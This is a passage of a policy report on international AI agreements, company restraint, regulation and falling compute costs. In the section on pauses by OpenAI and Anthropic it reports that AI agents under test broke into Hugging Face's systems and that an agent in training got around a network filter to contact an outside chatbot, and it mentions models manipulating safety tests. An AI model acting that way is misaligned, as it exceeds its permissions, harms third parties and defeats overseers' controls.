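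The draft also restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and the design and manufacture of AI chips. Without these restrictions, better methods would let developers build increasingly capable AI within the same training limit. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, which would act only by consensus. Other states could join the agreement and suggest amendments, but could vote only if the council admitted them. States that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

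Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would still face the draft's penalties after it left.

The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
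- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and proliferation.
- A single, globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The council needs consensus to change the agreement, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place after the other was satisfied.

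### Which requirements are worth their cost

Aarne and Petrie's inequality is a rough test of whether a requirement makes an agreement more stable. In their main example, a requirement that reduces the agreement's value to each party by a tenth passes only if it also lowers a cheater's chance of winning by more than 7 percentage points.

| Requirement | What it adds to assurance | What it adds to the reward for cheating or staying out |
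|---|---|---|
| **Training limits** | A number that inspectors can check | Useful models that only cheats and outsiders can build |
| **Chip consolidation** | Few places to hide a large run | Freedom from handing over small or military clusters |
| **Control of chip production** | Slower growth of capacity for a breakout | A market for any outsider with its own factories |
| **Research restrictions** | Training limits that keep their meaning | Discoveries that rivals have stopped looking for |
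| **Exit terms and no end date** | No building up capacity and then leaving | Freedom from a commitment that is hard to undo |

Chip consolidation probably achieves the most for the burden it imposes. It makes the other limits checkable, and the owners of large data centres give up relatively little because they keep their chips and can still run existing models. But it works less well for small sites, which are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. At the training speed they assume, 10,000 H100s would reach the prohibited 10^24 operations in 28 hours, and 1,000 would take 12 days.

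Inspectors could not count on catching a training run that only just broke the rule. The low limit gives them a margin, because a run a hundred times larger would occupy 1,000 H100s for more than three years. But a stricter limit also increases what a cheat or an outsider gains by ignoring it.

The research restrictions look like the weakest part of the agreement. They may be indispensable, but they require governments to monitor what people think about and write down. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which makes interviews and employment checks feasible. They concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. A secret discovery would also be more valuable than usual because no law-abiding rival would be working on the same problem. It would also reduce the number of hidden chips needed for the next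 violation.

The draft's wording would also cause honest disputes. It restricts research that would "significantly increase" a general-purpose model's capabilities towards superintelligence, and two competent reviewers could disagree about whether many papers meet that test. A list of approved techniques would settle some cases in advance, and a member would have five days to explain a suspicious activity. These provisions are close to what Chayes and Chayes recommend. But the draft also treats any unauthorised development beyond its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so it makes little allowance for innocent mistakes, which Chayes and Chayes expected to be common.

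Some terms make joining easier but leave members less sure that others are complying. The council has to approve short-notice inspections by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to make up for this. It also lets members keep their chips, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a breakout might take a decade or more if members had no chips or chip factories.

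MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why rivals might accept such terms. Enemies have often joined forces against a greater danger, as the Soviet Union and the Western Allies did against Nazi Germany, and as China's Nationalists and Communists did against Japan. The essay describes a scenario in which one of the two powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

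The comparison with past alliances is more useful for explaining how a coalition might form than how it would last. The alliances on MIRI's list held for between two and ten years, and some broke earlier than their members hoped. Venice, for example, left the Holy League in 1573 to make a separate peace with the Ottomans. Those allies were also fighting an enemy that was already attacking them, whereas the danger in an AI coalition would come from a system that a member might build and could see as a prize.

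### An agreement on safety practices alone

A shallower agreement would not limit AI development. It would only verify that developers take precautions, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. This would expose fewer secrets, and many more states could join.

Suppose two evenly matched rivals are racing, with a 30% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. The risk falls to 20% if both follow the agreed practices and to 25% if only one does. Each side's chance of finishing first without a catastrophe is then 35% without the agreement and 40% with it. A side that secretly cuts corners gains if this raises its chance of finishing first from 50% to more than about 53%. The threat of ending the agreement is a weak deterrent, because that would lower the cheater's chance of winning safely by only five percentage points. A shallow agreement like this lasts if good practice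 slows development very little, and otherwise it also needs enforcement.

MIRI sketches a path that begins with shallow steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between officials, disclose some information about their most powerful systems, and warn each other of major training runs. Verified training limits would come later. Inspection methods tested in the early stages would still be useful then, but good early compliance would be much weaker evidence that the two countries would comply with the stricter limits, for the reason Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave.

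### Sharing technology with the laggard

States may accept stricter limits if they get something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful technology and the leader shares some of its other discoveries.

In each round of the model, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery is useful, especially while the rival lacks it, and has a small chance of being the breakthrough to "transformative AI". The first state to reach the breakthrough benefits in every later round, and the other suffers. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research,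 the bargain ends permanently and both may race.

The leader can offer to share its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to race, but this bargain fails if the gap between them is too small or too large. If it is too small, the laggard has a good chance of overtaking the leader and prefers to race. If it is too large, the leader is almost certain to win anyway, so it gains little by sharing. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, and losing the race carries a penalty of 4 per round. The bargain then works only if the gap is two discoveries, because the laggard races if the gap is one and the leader stops sharing if it is three or more.

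If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the bargain fails at every gap. The laggard would accept it, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to make the necessary concessions. Higher stakes can therefore help this kind of bargain, because protection against losing is worth more to the leader when the loss would be worse. In Aarne and Petrie's model, by contrast, a larger prize makes an agreement less stable.

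The gap between leader and laggard has an upper limit only when ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a distant laggard gives up without compensation. If they are worth a great deal, the leader will not share them, the laggard will not stop research, and the two race however large the gap is. But harmful accidents give even a secure leader a reason to compensate its rival for stopping.

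Sharing technology is often a better way than paying cash for a leader to persuade a laggard to leave the race. If the leader paid cash, its technical lead would keep growing until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise.

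Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive in some cases when the leader cannot see the laggard's research, and in other cases when the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. Secret research is not worthwhile for the laggard if the breakthrough is many rounds away or if accidents are likely or severe. This is less reassuring near superintelligence, when a laggard might think one more discovery would be enough.

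The bargain also ends with the leader reaching the breakthrough first, so it fits non-proliferation much better than a mutual pause. It would leave China permanently in second place, which Salib thinks China would refuse. And the leader has less to offer if the laggard can already copy its work, as Chinese developers do to a considerable extent. Nobody has worked out how many months of AI progress correspond to a gap of two discoveries, and Stafford and Trager leave that question aside.

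### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, as their precedent. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a text to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. States without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between themselves and the states that had them, and several could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the text from 1967, and the final version protected civilian nuclear programmes and committed all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. It also called for eventual nuclear disarmament.

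The treaty now has 191 parties, and only nine states have nuclear weapons, though about 40 could build them. It is hard to say how much of this restraint resulted from the bargain. Some members never wanted a bomb, so the treaty required little change from them, and others had an American guarantee of protection. Studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, but that membership of the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. One historian denies that the United States saw the treaty as a promise of assistance.

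Atoms for Peace, the American programme of nuclear assistance, began in 1953, and some of the technology and trained staff it spread ended up in weapons programmes. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that this problem would be worse with AI, because a general-purpose model is harder to separate from its dangerous uses than a power reactor is from a bomb.

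An AI agreement would also have to meet a higher standard of success than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Many people regard the NPT as a success even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside an AI agreement would be comparable to a mass nuclear exchange.

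The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it required members to stop trading those chemicals with states that stayed out. Developing countries received extra time to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade measures, because they changed the choice facing each outsider. Suppose staying out saves a country 4 but costs it 1 for every member it can no longer trade with. The country gains by staying out when three others have joined, but loses by staying out when five have. Once enough states are members, the rest join out of self-interest. Outsiders could also believe that members would enforce the measures, because the measures kept production from moving abroad and so protected the members' own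 industries.

When Russia announced in 1995 that it could not stop producing CFCs on time, the other parties arranged money to close its factories and restricted its exports. Russia lacked the capacity to comply, as Chayes and Chayes would have expected, but the other parties used pressure as well as help.

The MIRI draft uses chips in much the same way. Members could own and buy AI chips, while outsiders normally could not. This could be a powerful incentive for most countries, since TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and ASML in the Netherlands makes all of the most advanced lithography machines used to produce them. However, outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states over the internet, so a country could stay out, avoid inspections at home and keep much of the benefit. Scher and colleagues note that members could close this gap if necessary.

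An AI agreement would differ from the Montreal Protocol in two ways that are harder to fix. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, so countries gave up fairly little, while a government that wants military dominance has no obvious substitute for superintelligence. Trade measures also work on countries that need the agreement's members more than the members need them. These measures might bring in dozens of smaller states, but they would not bring in the United States, and they would put less pressure on China as its own chip industry grew.

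### The talks between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues note that the United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. The two countries' newest arrangements on AI are shallow. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. The dialogue covers both the risks and the benefits of AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

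Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims on 10 November, a week before another meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human judgement. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but his agenda included no inspections and no limits on training, chips or research. At the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He announced "joint guardrails" in November with no published terms, and the two presidents expect to meet again in December.

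Neither government has to give up anything it wants under these arrangements, so both will probably comply, but their compliance will be weak evidence of whether they would keep a training limit. The incident channel could still be valuable because it lets a government ask about an accident before treating it as an attack. Chayes and Chayes thought treaties should manage this sort of ambiguity.

Wagman, who formerly led Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks a more ambitious pact is possible without trust. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs rather than on a general speed limit. These signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If they showed that a dangerous capability was arriving faster than the safeguards, both sides would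 slow or pause specified work. She considers perfect verification impossible and would aim to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each government is better off complying.

Such a pact would restrict the parties little at signing and much more once the warning signs appeared. It might be easier to sign than the MIRI draft, because neither side would know who would be ahead when the stricter limits took effect. But those limits would take effect just when the rewards seemed closest, and the side that was ahead could dispute whether the signs had appeared. The parties would have to agree on the measurements and penalties beforehand, which brings back most of the hard bargaining that the design was meant to postpone.

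Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any agreement to restrict AI development. They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. China is also behind, so it would gain by slowing everyone else. They call meaningful verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and design a phishing campaign. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section containing this argument. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, chip-making tools and expertise.

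Dodge and Hochberg's point about domestic enforcement is serious, because an independent press and courts make secret cheating harder in the United States than in China. Their argument about verification is weaker, because it applies to rules about how people use a model, whereas the MIRI draft limits large training runs and the chips they need. Their preferred policy also depends on controlling chips, and they report that smuggled servers and rented cloud computing badly undermine current controls. If governments can't track chips well enough to support an agreement, they will also struggle to deny them to a determined rival.

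The sceptics also disagree about what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing is eager for limits because it intends to break them, while Salib and the Australian Institute of International Affairs doubt that it would accept limits that left it behind. An offer of equal limits with inspections on both sides could help show which view is right, but neither government is known to have made one.

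## What is asked of AI companies and why their restraint lapses

A government that signs an AI agreement makes a promise about work done mostly by others. In the United States, private companies control the models and most of the chips, and employ nearly all of the research staff. To keep its promise, the government has to change what those companies do, by law, through contract conditions, or by asking. A company that complies may have to postpone a training run, hold back a finished model, move researchers to other work, and let outsiders see its secrets.

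### What restraint costs a company

On 30 November 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described some of what restraint requires in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Most of the staff it had moved earlier came from the teams that train and run models.

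*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. Anthropic also has new shareholders to answer to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that its shares began trading on 19 November and its market value reached $2 trillion that day before settling at around $1.3 trillion.

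A company that expects its rivals to continue will usually continue too, as a simple example shows. Suppose two equal companies are about to release competing models in a market worth 100. If they release together, each earns 50. If only one delays for safety work, it earns 40 and its rival earns 60. The safety work costs 2 and lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt both companies, a reduction worth 3 to each.

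If both companies delay, each ends up with 54, and if neither does, each ends up with 50. If only one delays, it gets 41 and the other gets 63. Each company therefore gets 9 more by going ahead than by delaying, whatever the other does. Two states may face the same prisoner's dilemma, but two American companies, unlike states, have a government above them that can change the payoffs.

Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that outsiders can see and that don't burden a company much. In the example, a company that delayed alone would benefit only if better recruitment were worth more than 9.

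### Anthropic's conditional pledge

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, included a promise that did not depend on its rivals. The company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

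The new promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. They cover three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
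- **All competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

No promise to delay applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The promise that applies to a company with a significant lead can also lapse, because delaying shrinks the lead. A company that is four months ahead and delays for three is then only one month ahead, and may decide that its lead is no longer significant.

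If every company adopted the same policy, the result would depend on where they started. If they already had strong safeguards and could prove it to one another, they would have to keep them, but if they didn't have such safeguards, each could wait for evidence about the others and never have to delay. As in the stag hunt described earlier, there is a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the pledge does not move companies from the bad one to the good one.

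Anthropic's defence is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, identifies this collective action problem as the main justification for the change. The argument is sound if other developers would advance just as fast without Anthropic, but weaker if they learn a lot from the leader, as Chinese developers do. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before keeping it became difficult.

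In the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant objected that the old policy was clearly written as unconditional, and that if the promise depended on other companies, the policy could have stated this from the start. If rivals expect a company to rewrite any later pledge when competition intensifies, they have little reason to hold back in return.

The revised policy makes it easier to see what the company is doing. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other developers create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. A significantly redacted report on a highly capable model also needs outside review. But the reviewers can only comment, and the board can change the policy after consulting the trust.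 Version 3.4, which took effect in July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

### Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

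| Company | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | The release of GPT-6 Astra, which began on 3 September |
| **Anthropic, August** | Outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Model releases, including Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
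| **OpenAI, September** | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | Work on less capable models |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Safety and security work, with more staff |

The August pauses were partial and brief, and each company released a new flagship model within days of its pause ending or being announced. OpenAI's pause did not prevent another escape. The company says that an agent in a training run got around a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, and that the broader pause followed. OpenAI then decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision Nautilus attributes to safety concerns.

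These decisions are evidence that a company will accept a loss to fix a problem it has seen, but much weaker evidence that one would accept a long pause to avoid a danger it has not seen. Anthropic's November delay comes closest to such a pause, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. In every case, though, the company itself chose what to stop and when to restart.

The effect of restraint also depends on which kind of work stops. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that withholds a model loses sales but can still use it to develop the next one. Withholding therefore protects the public from misuse of the model but does little to slow frontier development.

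Anthropic has also taken a small step on internal use. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The two rules may not cover exactly the same models, but the difference is a rough sign of how much more restraint a company can accept when its rivals must show it too.

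### The call to pace the frontier

By September, employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called on governments to pace frontier development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the phrase and proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

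Amodei hoped that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", as a joint delay does in the example above. But he committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Competition law generally prevents rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and he accepted that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

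The replies followed the same pattern. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators, while Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. The most concrete promise was about what outsiders could see, and no company committed to slowing down by a stated amount.

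Companies have found it hard to keep even the promise of access in full. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the work with evaluators but says that companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Companies therefore face a trade-off between transparency and security like the one that limits inspections between states.

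Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing down. A leading company can gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up, which is a good reason not to let Anthropic choose the pace. But this does not show that the current pace is safe, and Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse.

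### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

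Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the Accord with agreements that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States negotiates with companies to address national security risks from foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The article, written by someone whose team negotiated such agreements, finds nothing in the Accord that legally compels the companies to act or changes their commercial incentives.

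The table applies the four criteria to each clause as quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. A clause is "verifiable" if an outsider could confirm compliance at a given moment, and "monitorable" if someone could track compliance over time.

| Clause | Effective? | Verifiable? | Monitorable? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls on dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking** | Perhaps, but "robust" has no definition | Not without access to the company | By the company | No |
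| **An internal team to check the controls** | Only if managers act on its findings | Its existence, but not its influence | By the company | No |
| **An independent auditor or evaluator** | Yes, if the auditor has enough access | The hiring, but not necessarily the findings | As often as the company allows | No |
| **An independent board committee** | Yes, if it is willing to overrule managers | Its membership | Through reports to the board | No |
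| **Regular meetings to set standards** | Depends on the standards | Yes | Only if the companies publish the results | No |

The audit clause is the strongest because it involves someone outside the company. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still comply.

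The wording is weak in most places. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, and the former investment official finds the firmer word "will" only in the promise to meet regularly. That reading slightly understates the commitment, because the closing passage also says the companies are "committed to doing this". A company that publicly said it had the controls when it did not might also face a claim that it had deceived customers or investors. But that claim would be about the false statement, so a company could avoid the risk by saying less.

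The Accord's defenders see it as a common baseline. In a statement quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of audits and reviews. Amodei writes that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The text also states that turning the controls into law may make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering this.

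Their best argument is that if every rival pays for an audit, no company falls behind by paying for one, and auditors gain experience that a later law could use. This is a reasonable case for the Accord as preparation for regulation, but the Accord does very little to restrict AI development because it doesn't address the pace of development. According to Nautilus, the psychologist Gary Marcus made this objection, and the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall added that companies could define safety for themselves and faced no stated consequences for a breach.

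### Laws that bind every competitor

A law can require the same caution from every company. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of the developers it covers, and the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the providers of general-purpose models. In the earlier example, a rule that made both companies delay would raise each one's result from 50 to 54. Neither would lose customers to the other, so both should prefer the rule to an open race.

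They may still disagree about how strict it should be. Amodei proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use, or release if the risk was unacceptable. He wants federal law to leave states largely free to set stricter rules, and does not want compliance to protect companies from liability for harm.

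Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with many of these proposals but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. Common Dreams reports his claim that the only federal bill the company had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm. If he is right, the company may privately prefer a common rule that places little burden on it. He suggests a good test, which is to write the bill that Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

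A domestic rule would not protect cautious American companies from losing ground to Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If every American company delayed by six weeks, their order would stay the same, but together they would lose about 12% to 23% of that lead, unless Chinese progress also slowed because there was less American work to copy. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each new generation would reduce the lead more. With two generations a year, AI-assisted research could go without the newest models for four to six months of every year, though it could continue with older ones.

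The European rules reach somewhat further because they apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the European Union, including Chinese developers that want European customers. The rules do not cover models offered only in China, and the Act excludes models built for the Chinese military in any case. Removing the rest of the disadvantage that companies face against foreign rivals takes an international agreement or some other way of restraining those rivals.

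### Weak penalties and ways around the rules

In the two-company example, a company gains an extra 9 by going ahead instead of delaying. If regulators caught half of all violations, the fine would have to be above 18 to deter a violation. If the market of 100 stands for $10 billion, that fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

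The European fines are much larger, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But 3% of annual turnover is only about 11 days of revenue. If the fine were the only consequence, a company that would lose more than a quarter of its revenue during a six-week delay would do better to pay the maximum. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which would take away the reward for breaking the rules. A power to block training or release could deter violations in the same way, if regulators learned of the danger in time.

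Companies can also avoid a rule by staying outside its scope. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds spare small companies, but they also reward a developer for staying just below one. A rule that applies only to released models lets a company use its most powerful system internally, where that system may do the most to speed up research.

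Companies can also meet a rule's formal requirements without serving its purpose. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, and worries that any company could game a required risk report if it wanted to. Keeping separate documents is not necessarily evasive, since a law and a company policy may cover different things. But the separate documents show why a regulator needs to be able to test a company's claims as well as collect them.

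Some critics think testing would not be enough either. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so reviewing each model could legitimize reckless development. To avoid case-by-case judgements, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced development until federal rules are in place. This would be harder to get around, but it would cost companies more and give a greater advantage to any foreign developer that carried on.

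### Redirecting research instead of stopping it

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a less demanding form of restraint. Its paper *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends first defining the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. The company could instead work on making automation safer or on bringing existing AI into wider use.

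Moving researchers from the riskiest research to other work could cost companies much less than a halt. Suppose a team's work is worth 100 to a company if it does the riskiest research and 70 if it makes existing models more useful. The company would lose 100 if the team had to stop work, but 30 if the team changed tasks. A payment of slightly more than 30 for switching, or a charge of the same size for carrying on, would be enough to persuade the company to switch. The payment might have to be larger if a rival was still doing the risky research, because the company would also lose ground.

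If companies are paid to give up risky projects, they could start such projects, or exaggerate their plans for them, to collect the money. Charging companies for risky projects avoids that problem but gives them a reason to describe risky work as something else. Either method needs officials who can tell risky research from other research, which can be difficult because the same improvement in training may make a model both safer and more capable.

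Fist and colleagues recognise that the government does not yet have the information it needs. They recommend laws on transparency about automated research and point to bills already in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Both duties would apply even to models that are never released.

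They are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, so they want measures that would be worth having even if automated research proves less dangerous than its critics fear. They also want to avoid rules that disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. Redirecting research avoids this among American companies if they all face the same incentives, but it avoids it internationally only if foreign developers redirect their research too. The proposal therefore also includes technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other.

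## How falling costs make AI harder to contain

Rules for the leading AI companies restrain only those who can afford to build the most powerful systems. As these systems become cheaper, more people can build them, so a restriction can weaken even if every party complies and the terms stay the same. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

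Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls in cost to two causes. Better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation. Chips turn the money spent on a training run, *i*, into a compute budget *b* = f_h(*i*), and algorithms turn that budget into performance *p* = f_a(*b*). Both functions rise over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together these trends cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 each year, close to the classifier's 3.8.

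As costs fall, more actors can reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Everyone also gets more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and others will reach it later. Under non-proliferation, the leader can use the time in between to build defences with its stronger models, whereas a mutual pause stops the leader's progress while costs keep falling for everyone behind it.

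In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), Matan Chorev, who directs its research on global risks, expects emerging powers to fall further behind the great powers because none of them has the combination of chips, compute, capital, talent and energy that frontier AI requires. This is compatible with the access effect, since a country can fall further behind the frontier and still acquire, a few years late, a capability that was once dangerous enough to restrict.

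### When enforcement outgrows its budget

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how falling costs affect a regime that tries to keep a dangerous capability from actors it does not trust. Each actor compares the value of the capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and the gap between demand and the access the regime will tolerate grows. The regime has to hold back all of this excess demand, and the burden may eventually exceed what it can sustain.

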